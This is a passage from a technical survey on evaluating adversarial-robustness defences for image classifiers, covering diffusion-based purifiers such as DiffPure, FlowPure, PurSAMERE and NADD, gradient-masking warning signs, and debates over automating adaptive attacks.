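Here ℓ is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards an error. The gradient now passes through the generator only once. On MNIST, this attack succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 0.0027 compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial images itself, which undermines the assumption that images that are likely under the model are safe.

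However, these images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its gradient descent only approximates the closest image the generator can produce, so it changes even the generator's own images, and this inaccuracy happened to disrupt the attack. Attacking the real system with BPDA reduced its accuracy to 55%.

### How DiffPure purifies an image

Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise from images. To generate a new image, they start with pure noise and remove a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to build a purifier called DiffPure. It works as follows:

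1. Shrink the input $x_a$ slightly and add noise up to a chosen level t*:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\; \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to zero. Each small step removes some noise and, in the standard version, adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

Under a common noise schedule with 1,000 steps, stopping after 100 gives α ≈ 0.90 and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models normally use for colour values. An attack budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 0.063 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change allowed.

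The amount of noise, like the strength of compression, involves a trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that increasing the noise from 100 steps to 150 at 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

Nie and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of noisy adversarial images and noisy clean images never increases as more noise is added. The theorem does not establish how much divergence remains at the noise level the method uses.

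For a single image, the remaining difference is large. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that PGD perturbations at 8/255 had an average L2 length of about 1.08 on CIFAR-10, or 2.15 on the diffusion model's scale. Step 1 shrinks this to about 2.04. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the perturbation is more than six standard deviations long. Someone who knew the original image and the perturbation could easily tell whether the noisy image contained the perturbation. Adding noise does not remove the perturbation by itself, so much of the removal has to happen during denoising.

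A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean image by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. This bound is smallest with no purification, so it does not imply that purification brings the image closer to the clean one.

### Four ways to obtain a gradient

Differentiating through DiffPure normally means storing the results of every layer of the network at every denoising step. The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of steps and soon exceeds what a graphics processor has. The gradient is also a product of one Jacobian per step. If each of 100 Jacobians shrank the gradient by 10%, only about 0.003% of it would remain, while growth of 10% per step would multiply it by nearly 14,000. Randomness adds to the computation, since an attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step has to go forwards and backwards through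 the purifier 4,000 times for each image.

Identity BPDA avoids the problem by leaving the purifier out of the backward pass. It takes little computation, but it assumes that a change to the input produces a similar change in the purified image.

Nie and colleagues instead treated the denoising as a differential equation and used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. Solving this equation also reconstructs the intermediate images, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The gradient is accurate only if the solver's numerical errors are small.

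Those errors can build up over many steps. Suppose each forward step multiplies a number by 0.9, moving it 10% of the way to zero. Retracing the step from its end point adds back 10% of the smaller number, multiplying it by 1.1, so the number returns to only 0.99 of its starting value. After 100 steps forward and 100 back, it returns to only 37% of that value. When the retraced path is this far off, a gradient computed along it is computed at the wrong images.

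Lee and Kim (2023) proposed a surrogate process in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so the attacker differentiates through a shortened version of the purifier that fits in memory. This gives the exact gradient of the shortened purifier, which approximates the gradient of the real one.

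Gradient checkpointing computes the exact gradient of the real purifier, using less memory but more time. The program stores only the image at the start of each denoising step. During the backward pass, it recomputes one step at a time with the same random numbers, uses the results and discards them. This adds roughly one forward pass. Li and colleagues used checkpointing, as did Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*.

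*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) computes gradients segment by segment for the same reason. It also adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps, which disrupts the purification at those steps. The gradient of this loss passes through fewer Jacobians than the gradient of a loss computed only from the classifier's output.

### Re-evaluations of DiffPure

Lee and Kim attacked several purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, mostly using PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. They obtained gradients directly where memory allowed and through a surrogate where it did not. The table compares the lowest accuracy they measured with the accuracy under BPDA:

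| Defence | BPDA | Gradients through the defence or a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, which pulls the image towards the input while denoising | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP, an earlier purifier of a similar kind | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, which does not use diffusion | 47.18% | 0.00% |

For DiffPure, the adjoint method gave 74.38%, much closer to the BPDA result than to the surrogate one. The choice of attack also mattered. With the surrogate, AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.60%, nearly 17 points higher than PGD with EOT did. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the difference was only about two points. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT, using direct gradients if possible and a surrogate otherwise.

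They also attacked SODEF, a defence based on differential equations that does not use diffusion. When the attack computed gradients with the adjoint method, accuracy was 57.76%, compared with 53.69% for the classifier without SODEF. Direct gradients reduced it to 49.28%, so SODEF had weakened the classifier, although the original evaluation had suggested an improvement.

Li and colleagues thought Lee and Kim's attack was still too weak because the surrogate doesn't give the full gradient. With checkpointing, many steps and many random draws, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 51.13% to 45.83%. Lee and Kim's figure of 46.84% was for a smaller classifier, so the improvement from exact gradients was about five points, rather than the one-point difference between 46.84% and 45.83%.

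Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients can itself hinder an attack. Suppose the loss gradient at a pixel is +1 on 60% of the purifier's random draws and −1.5 on the other 40%. The average is zero, so EOT leaves the pixel unchanged, even though raising it might fool the system on 60% of the draws. DiffHammer instead looks for draws that share a weakness and concentrates on those. The paper reports that this works within 10 to 30 iterations.

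DiffHammer also accounts for repeated submissions of the same image. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) ran it against several purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images at a time. Under attack, DiffPure's average accuracy was 40.64%, and it labelled only 17.70% of the images correctly on all ten submissions. The attack did not cause all of those failures, because even on clean images DiffPure's average accuracy was 89.99%, and it labelled 73.69% correctly on all ten submissions.

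The stronger attack, DiffHammer, also reversed the ranking of DiffPure and ADBM. Li and colleagues proposed ADBM, which fine-tunes DiffPure's diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. In their own tests, ADBM was more robust than DiffPure, at 47.7% against 42.2%. When Collaert and colleagues tested both defences with DiffHammer, ADBM's average accuracy was 32.35%, eight points below DiffPure's.

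Liu, Liu and colleagues went further and gave the attacker the purifier's random numbers. With those fixed, the purifier always gives the same output for the same input, so the attacker doesn't need to average over its randomness. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the results, with DiffPure's accuracy at 16.8% with the standard sampler and 4.98% with DDIM, a sampler that adds no noise during denoising.

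The main tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are therefore:

| Evaluation | Gradient | Random draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | Adjoint method | Averaged | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | Surrogate | Averaged, 20 per step | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues, larger classifier | Exact | Averaged, many per step | 45.83% |
| Collaert and colleagues, DiffHammer | Surrogate | Selected by shared weakness | 40.64% |
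| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Exact | Known to the attacker | 16.8% |

The last row assumes an attacker who knows the random numbers DiffPure will draw, so it measures how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing them. An ordinary white-box attacker can't predict these numbers, so 16.8% is not an estimate of DiffPure's accuracy in use.

### Purified images are further from the original

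Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moves adversarial images further from the clean originals, which is evidence against the natural explanation that its remaining robustness comes from removing the perturbation and recovering the original image. On CIFAR-10 with the standard sampler, purification raised the average L2 distance between the clean image and its adversarial version from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any colour value from 0.031 to 0.316. Structural similarity, a measure closer to human perception that equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Purification also moved images away from the originals with less random samplers, on ImageNet, and when the perturbation was uniform random noise.

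Identity BPDA does very badly against DiffPure partly because DiffPure's output neither stays close to the input nor changes in the same way as the input.

Another explanation is that purification makes adversarial images as a group look more like clean images, even if it does not recover each one. Liu and Wei found that purification does bring the two groups closer, by a standard measure of the distance between sets of images. But across purifiers and noise levels, the purified sets closest to clean images did not consistently give the highest robust accuracy. By contrast, Räber and colleagues attribute the robustness of learned compression to how realistic the reconstructed images are.

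### Randomness and compression

Liu and Wei trace DiffPure's measured robustness partly to the randomness of the purifier. When they purified the same image repeatedly with different random numbers, the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of 0.22. When they fixed the random numbers and varied the input slightly, the correlation was 0.93. By their measure, the randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did.

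The other source is compression of the space around an image. With the random numbers fixed, inputs spread over a radius of about 1.00 around a clean image ended up within a radius of 0.24. The diffusion model's denoising directions converge on likely images, which draws nearby inputs together. This shrinks changes that lead away from natural images but largely preserves those that lead from one natural image to another.

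With a fixed set of random numbers, purification moves nearby inputs to roughly the same new place. They end up closer to one another, although usually further from the original image than they were before purification. The classifier's answer then depends less on the perturbation. But shrinking a perturbation of 8/255 to a quarter of its size would still leave about 2/255, which is enough to fool an ordinary classifier on many images, and an attacker can also choose directions that shrink less. Low accuracy is therefore unsurprising when the attacker knows the random numbers.

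Liu and Wei's decomposition is

$$\text{measured robustness} = \text{robustness with known draws} + \text{residual due to randomness}$$

If Lee and Kim's 46.84% is the measured figure and 16.8% is the first term, about 30 points come from randomness. The size of the residual depends on the angle between the direction the attack finds and the best direction for the particular draw. Different draws have different best directions, and their average can be far from all of them. Drawing more samples estimates that average more accurately but doesn't bring it closer to the best direction for any one draw.

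Liu and Wei describe the residual as gradient masking, which seems only partly right. If an attacker has one attempt and cannot predict the draw, a perturbation that works for a single draw is nearly useless, so the protection against it is real. Masking occurs when a perturbation that fools the system on many draws exists but averaging fails to find it. DiffHammer's result of 40.64% suggests that at least six of the 30 points were masking, although this compares tests run by different groups. Nobody has shown how much of the rest a better attack could remove.

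Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue from theory that a gradient attack on the whole system targets the diffusion model as well as the classifier. On this view, a perturbation can steer the diffusion model into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong, so it does not need to survive purification. They reject the idea that diffusion models project adversarial images back onto the natural ones. Their argument agrees with the finding that attacks succeed much more often when they use gradients through the purifier.

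A diffusion purifier may still have real robustness. Liu, Liu and colleagues also trained the diffusion model against adversarial perturbations, a method they call ADDT. When the attacker knew the random numbers, this raised accuracy from 4.98% to 39.16% with DDIM, but only from 16.8% to 17.09% with the standard sampler. The 39.16% cannot come from unpredictable noise, which suggests that the diffusion model itself can learn to resist an attack, much as a classifier does in adversarial training.

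### FlowPure

Collaert and colleagues' FlowPure replaces the diffusion model with a flow, a network that moves an image along a path from one distribution to another. The deterministic version learns to move an adversarial image $x_0$ towards its clean original $x_1$. In training, it receives a point on the straight line between them, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$. To purify an image, it follows the predicted directions from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$.

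The purifier worked very well against the attack it was trained on, as long as the attacker ignored the purifier. On CIFAR-10, the version trained on PGD examples kept 92.23% accuracy under PGD and 96.00% on clean images, slightly above the unprotected classifier's 95.81%. When the attacker used gradients through the purifier, accuracy fell to 1.17%.

A second version adds noise to the input first, like DiffPure, and more noise along the path. Under DiffHammer it averaged 43.12%, compared with 40.64% for DiffPure, and labelled 21.87% of images correctly on all ten submissions, compared with 17.70%. The difference between the averages is small, given that each comes from three runs on 512 images and has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100 the averages are nearly equal, at 16.06% and 15.87%. FlowPure's accuracy differs less between BPDA and DiffHammer than that of other purifiers,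 and Collaert and colleagues suggest from this that it masks gradients less. However, the gap in average accuracy is almost the same for DiffPure, at 31.1 points compared with 30.8 for FlowPure.

Collaert and colleagues conclude that no purifier in their study, including their own, offers meaningful protection against an attacker with full access, and that adversarial training does better in that setting. They argue that researchers should do more to study attackers who don't know about the purifier, because they expect such attackers to be more common in practice.

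### PurSAMERE

Hoang and colleagues designed PurSAMERE to avoid depending on unpredictable noise. It adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a score model (the type of network inside a diffusion model), and measures how far the result is from the starting image. The average distance over several noise samples is the reconstruction error, which tends to be smaller for likely images. PurSAMERE searches within a set L2 distance of the input for an image with a low error, going through 232 decreasing noise levels. The search also favours flat regions, where small changes to the image don't raise the error much. The noise samples come from fixed seeds that the attacker knows, so the same input always gives the same output.

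The search distance controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Search distance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

Hoang and colleagues compare the 69.08% with the 39.16% that Liu, Liu and colleagues obtained with ADDT. The comparison is unfair because Liu, Liu and colleagues computed exact gradients, while every white-box attack on PurSAMERE used BPDA with the identity. Running the attack for 200 steps instead of 20 made little difference, with accuracy at 67.9% on 1,000 images, but more steps don't correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

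Results for other purifiers suggest that the identity could be seriously misleading here. DISCO fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0.00% with direct gradients. The two FlowPure versions that are also deterministic fell from 13.34% and 23.43% under BPDA to about 1% under DiffHammer.

Hoang and colleagues used BPDA because the purifier contains projections and an iterative search, which make it hard to differentiate. But projections have useful derivatives almost everywhere, and checkpointing can limit the memory a long search needs. Each search step already uses a gradient, so the attack would have to compute second derivatives, which is possible but takes a lot of computation. A surrogate with fewer noise levels would take less. Until someone tries one of these attacks, 69.08% is a weak upper bound on PurSAMERE's robust accuracy. Because the seeds are fixed, the result at least doesn't depend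 on hiding random numbers from the attacker.

### NADD

DiffPure can't add much noise without losing the content of the image. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise and compensates by pulling the image back towards the input during the early denoising steps. The target of this pull is the input plus a random vector whose length lies in a set range, which is meant to keep the result close to the input without reproducing the perturbation.

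In their own tests, robust accuracy was close to zero when the pull continued to the end of the denoising, because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation along with the image. They therefore stop the pull partway through. GDMP also pulls towards the input, and they attribute its poor result in Lee and Kim's tests to the same effect.

The attack on CIFAR-10 was fairly strong. The purifier uses at most 38 noise levels, few enough for the attack to use full gradients, and PGD ran for 200 steps with 20 draws per step and a perturbation limit of 8/255. On 512 images, NADD kept 59.52% accuracy, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure and 55.82% for Lee and Kim's multi-stage purifier. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture kept 66.01% under PGD.

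Nguyen and colleagues report a record robust accuracy of 44.23% for NADD on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, which they say beats adversarial training as well as other purifiers. But they compare NADD with only four adversarially trained models, and one of the models Räber and colleagues tested kept 51.10% at twice that budget without a purifier. The 44.23% is also probably too high, because it comes from AutoAttack, which is usually weaker than PGD with EOT against random purifiers. In Nguyen and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, NADD kept 71.09% under AutoAttack, almost 12 points more than under PGD.

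Nguyen and colleagues describe their defence, NADD, as not relying on gradient obfuscation, but they conjecture that more noise helps by misleading attacks that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. That is close to the effect Liu and Wei call masking. The main tests include neither DiffHammer nor an attack with known random numbers, and the paper leaves attacks tailored to NADD for future work. Räber and colleagues similarly criticised Lee and Kim for testing their own purifier only with the attack that had broken earlier ones.

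### Attacking one purifier to fool the others

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether keeping the choice of purifier secret protects a system. In their simple attack, PGDTransfer, the attacker runs PGD with EOT against a DDIM purifier, which is short enough to differentiate directly, and then submits the finished images to systems with other purifiers. The attacker gets no gradients or feedback from those systems.

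Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on eight target purifiers, including a mean filter, JPEG compression, DiffPure and several newer diffusion methods. At a budget of 4/255, the average success rate was 80.4%. They counted only images that all the systems had labelled correctly before the attack, and the budget is small enough that general damage to the images is unlikely to have caused the errors.

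All the systems used the same classifier, to test whether purifiers have weaknesses in common, so the attacker knew everything except the purifier. The shared classifier does not explain the result by itself, because attacks computed through weaker purifiers transferred poorly to the diffusion methods. The test is weaker evidence about an attacker who also has to guess the classifier.

The result matters for defences that switch between purifiers at random, because one perturbation can work against many of them. It also gives evaluators a test that takes little compute for purifiers that are too slow or too difficult to differentiate. They can attack a short DDIM purifier in front of the same classifier and submit the resulting images to the real system. If those images fool it more often than the direct attack did, the direct attack was too weak.

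## Telling a robust defence from a failed attack

High accuracy under attack can mean either that the defence is robust or that the attack failed, but a failed attack often produces other signs. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that a working gradient attack should not produce. Most take only a few extra runs to check, though these checks may not detect every case of gradient masking.

### Five warning signs

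An iterative attack such as PGD should find more adversarial examples than a one-step attack such as FGSM, because it can follow a curved loss. If FGSM finds more, PGD has probably become stuck, but bad settings can produce the same result. For example, ten steps of ε/20 move a colour value by at most ε/2, while FGSM moves it by ε. The comparison also misses the worst kind of gradient masking. If the attacks differentiate through a rounding step, every gradient is zero, so both return the original image and perform equally.

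A white-box attack should beat a black-box attack, because an attacker with full access can run any black-box attack too. This holds only for the best attack at each level of access, so it may mean little if one gradient attack does slightly worse than a black-box attack, but a large gap suggests that the gradients are misleading. With thermometer encoding, for example, adversarial images made on another network fooled the classifier more often than a direct attack did. The check needs a strong black-box attack, and some defences defeat black-box attacks as well.

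With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every image. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives all these grey images one label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be at most 10%. Any higher accuracy at that budget proves that the attack has missed adversarial examples. An attack that passes this check may still fail at a budget of 8/255, because gradients can be useless that close to an image and useful further away.

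Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. In the earlier linear FGSM example, flipping the label required shifting the margin loss by 1.5. A random perturbation typically shifts it by 0.035, and the best of 100,000 would shift it by about 0.15. Random search therefore succeeds only where adversarial examples are so common that a gradient attack should have found one easily. It also fails on most fragile networks, so its failure is not evidence of robustness. If the defence is random, the evaluator should also retest any success with new draws of the defence's randomness.

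A larger budget should lower accuracy, because it permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. Evaluators usually plot accuracy against the budget and check that it falls to zero. They need an iterative attack for this, because FGSM can give an almost flat curve even on an undefended network, as it did for Kurakin and colleagues.

Mądry and colleagues ran all these checks on their adversarially trained networks, and Athalye and colleagues' attacks did not invalidate their claims. Only two of the nine defences in the 2018 study did not have obfuscated gradients, Mądry and colleagues' and another form of adversarial training.

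### Three causes of obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking covers any defence that lacks useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues reserve "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable, as opposed to networks that learn to mislead gradient descent during training. They identified three causes:

| Cause | How it arises | Examples | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | An operation has no derivative, or numerical errors make the computed gradient wrong | Bit-depth reduction, JPEG, thermometer encoding | BPDA |
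| Stochastic gradients | The defence is random, and one draw gives a poor estimate | Random resizing and padding | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The defence runs a network many times, each time on the previous output | PixelDefend, Defense-GAN | A change of variables, or BPDA |

The gradients often help explain why an attack failed. Gradients that are exactly zero suggest rounding in the transformation or the arithmetic. Gradients that differ between two runs on the same image suggest randomness. If the gradients grow or shrink sharply as the defence runs for more iterations, the long computation is probably responsible. A defence can have several of these problems at once, as quilting and DiffPure do.

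Later research has found gradient masking that doesn't fit the three categories. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes two examples. In the first, called imbalanced gradients, one term of the loss dominates the direction of each step and misdirects the attack. An attack designed for this problem beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. The second occurs in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, which can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and loss weightings.

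### Diagnosing the error-correcting-codes defence

Verma and Swami's 2019 defence uses error-correcting codes, which add bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. Each class has a codeword of M zeros and ones, and each of M networks learns to predict one bit. The system chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the M predictions. Ten classes need at least four bits, and any more are redundant. For example, if every pair of codewords differs in at least five places, the system can still choose the right class when two networks predict the wrong bit. Each network learns a different division of the classes, which should make it harder for one perturbation to fool them all.

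Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at 0.5. They took the steep fall as evidence that the defence did not rely on gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because accuracy should have reached zero by 0.5. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey, so the true accuracy there is at most 10%, and the attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least about three images in ten.

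Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the source code, the chain of functions mentioned earlier: a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and, in the attack's cross-entropy loss, another logarithm. Softmax starts by exponentiating its inputs, which cancels the logarithm before it. For any positive scores v,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\log v)_k = \frac{e^{\log v_k}}{\sum_j e^{\log v_j}} = \frac{v_k}{\sum_j v_j}$$

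In exact arithmetic, the two functions together only rescale the scores so that they add up to 1, but on a computer each unnecessary function can lose precision. The sigmoid, which turns each network's output z into s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), can also block the gradient. Like the top probability of a very confident classifier, s rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17. The sigmoid's slope, s(1 − s), is then zero, so no gradient passes back to that network.

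Tramèr and colleagues repaired the attack by removing the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 fell below 20%. They report only the combined effect of these changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed. An attacker may simplify a system in this way, even if this changes its outputs slightly, as long as the final images fool the original system.

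The rest of the improvement came from a more thorough search. The attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts, with 100 steps per run, and counted an image as broken if it was misclassified at any step. These 45 runs per image brought accuracy under 5%. The same search might have achieved little on a defence that still had 57% accuracy, because more runs don't help much when the gradients are zero.

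### A differentiable front end that misleads gradient attacks

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found extreme gradient masking in a transformation that looks harmless, unlike the obviously fragile chain of functions in the error-correcting defence. Their front end is DnCNN, a convolutional network for removing noise from images. It is differentiable throughout and has a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients to flow.

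They put DnCNN in front of a classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained only the front end on adversarial examples. They used a tiny learning rate, of the order of 10⁻⁶, and at most one pass through the training data, whereas strong adversarial training on CIFAR-10 typically takes dozens of passes. The front end hardly changed the images, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. The table shows accuracies with ordinary classifiers behind the front end, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

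| Classifier | Clean | PGD, 50 steps and five starts | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

Without the front end, PGD reduced the accuracy of all four classifiers to about 0%. The tests used only 500 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images, but the differences are far larger than the sampling error.

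Several of the warning signs were present. The gradient-free Square Attack did much better than the gradient attacks. A version of PGD that estimates the gradient by changing groups of pixels slightly and measuring the loss also did much better in most cases, and it left the first classifier with 5% accuracy. Estimating the gradient makes PGD weaker on ordinary adversarially trained networks. One such network, a ResNet-18, kept 53% accuracy under the estimated version and 42% under the standard one. When Boytsov and colleagues added the front end to adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy also fell unusually slowly as the budget grew, and it did not reach zero even at a budget of 1, which permits any image.

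The BPDA attack confirmed that the defence was not robust. Boytsov and colleagues computed the classifier's gradient at the attacked image instead of at the front end's output, which makes their version nearly the same as an oblivious attack. An oblivious attack is normally the weaker test of a transformation defence, but this one broke practically every image, while PGD through the whole system, the textbook adaptive attack, failed on almost all of them. This suggests an easy extra check for any transformation defence. If accuracy is higher under the full gradient attack than under the oblivious one, the full attack has failed.

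Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical errors and do not identify exactly how the front end misleads the attack. One possibility is that its output is close to its input while its slope is not. The function

$$g(x) = x + 0.001\,\sin(3000x)$$

changes a colour value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level. Its slope is 1 + 3cos(3000x), which runs from −2 to 4 and is negative at about 39% of points, where a gradient step moves the value the wrong way. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the examples that PGD finds, and a small ripple of this kind could do that by spoiling the search, without making the system any more robust. Nobody has shown that DnCNN learns such a ripple, but it would explain why ignoring the front end's slope works so well.

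Adding randomness hid much of the evidence. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles of three models with front ends and picked one at random for each prediction and each gradient. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255 for classifiers that had first undergone adversarial training at 2/255:

| System | Clean | After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | After adding Square Attack | Images made without the front end |
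|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

Square Attack, the black-box check, reveals the problem immediately on the single model. On the ensemble, it lowers accuracy by less than two points, probably because it keeps or rejects each change by comparing losses that may come from different models. An evaluator who relied on AutoAttack would have credited the ensemble with 90.8% accuracy, when the best RobustBench model in the comparison had 71.1%. RobustBench does not accept random defences, but AutoAttack still runs on them. It shows an easily missed warning and suggests a version for random defences, but that version omits Square Attack.

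Boytsov and colleagues also tested whether random ensembles defeat AutoAttack in general. They combined three different architectures without front ends, each adversarially trained at 2/255. Attacked separately, the three models had an average accuracy of 30%. Standard PGD left the ensemble with 64% accuracy because it followed a different model's gradient from one step to the next, but AutoAttack with EOT reduced that to 29%. EOT can therefore deal with random switching between models, but if the individual models' gradients are misleading, their average usually is too.

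### How experts broke thirteen defences

The warning signs show that an attack has failed, but finding one that works can take much longer. Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 study records the whole process for thirteen defences, selected from three leading machine-learning conferences to illustrate different ideas. They reported on every defence they selected, including their suspicions after reading the paper and code, the attacks that failed, and the attack that worked. Earlier studies had mostly shown only the final attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this encouraged people to test their own defences with attacks that had broken earlier ones, without adapting the attacks.

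The share of defences that came with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The inventors of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the inventors of the thirteenth did not reply.

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' inventors had used. Tramèr and colleagues started with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and added complications only when it failed, because a simple attack's failures are easier to diagnose. They also identified six recurring themes. The most common, attacking the whole defence including any transformation, applied to only seven of the thirteen defences. Others, such as finding the one component that matters or making the loss consistent, applied to between three and six.

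The attack on a generative classifier by Li and colleagues shows how much trial and error the work can involve. The classifier gave each class a score made up of several terms, and a detector rejected suspicious inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term varied much between classes. Attacking that term with PGD reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the detector caught 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. They then tried to minimise the detector's score directly, which was slow and didn't work. The attack that finally worked on CIFAR-10 started from an ordinary image $x_t$ of another class and minimised

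$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where Φ(x) stands for the features that an early part of the system extracts from an image. Once the features match, anything the system computes from them matches too, including the detector's score. This attack always succeeded.

On MNIST, the attacks succeeded only 90% of the time. The classifier was randomised and also got clean images wrong 10% of the time, so either the attack or the classifier could have been at fault. Fixing the classifier's random numbers did not change its accuracy, but PGD then succeeded on every image, so the earlier failures probably came from the randomness. This check, also used in later tests of DiffPure, is a useful diagnostic for any randomised defence.

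### The dispute over automation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Responding to the same run of broken defences, Croce and Hein noted that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines had evaluated their defences badly, and blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that needs no tuning. They offered AutoAttack, a set of four fixed attacks, as a minimum test for every new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Because its settings are fixed, a defence's inventors cannot weaken the test by accident.

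These positions are compatible when AutoAttack succeeds, since an adversarial example counts however the attacker found it. They differ on how strongly AutoAttack's failure suggests that a defence is robust, which seems to depend on the defence. On most leading CIFAR-10 models, Xie and colleagues' much longer sequence of attacks barely improved on AutoAttack. On Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble, AutoAttack's estimate was wrong by more than 70 points, and on DiffPure it was far weaker than PGD with EOT. Transformation defences are often random or hard to differentiate, so they resemble the cases in which a fixed suite of attacks is least reliable.

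In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate some of the adaptation itself. They observed that experts mostly build attacks from standard parts, so they wrote a program, Adaptive AutoAttack, that searches for a good combination:

1. The program looks for a simplified version of the defended network that is easier to attack. It tries replacing the derivatives of individual operations, as in BPDA, and removing layers whose input and output have the same size. It judges each change by running Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
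2. It tries many attack algorithms, settings and losses on a small sample of images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats until one attack remains.
3. It sets aside the images which that attack breaks, and searches for another attack on the rest.

The simplified network only generates candidate images, and a candidate counts as a success only if it fools the original network. On ten of 24 defended models, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong or slightly stronger, and typically ran twice as fast. Yao and colleagues had added BPDA to AutoAttack for this comparison, so the gains do not come only from getting past operations that have no derivative.

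This program could find a repair like the one for the error-correcting defence, which consisted of removing functions, changing the loss and targeting more classes. But it can only combine parts that someone has already supplied. It also chooses the simplified network using one default attack, so it might overlook a change that helps only when combined with another. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they automate only part of the process and leave people to invent new attacks.

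Evaluators can also automate the check for warning signs. AUTO-ART screens a model for gradient masking before running any compute-intensive attacks, and Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations AUTO-ART flagged had masked gradients. That figure doesn't include masked models that the screen missed. Those errors are more serious because an evaluator would wrongly trust the attack results.

### Language-model agents as evaluators

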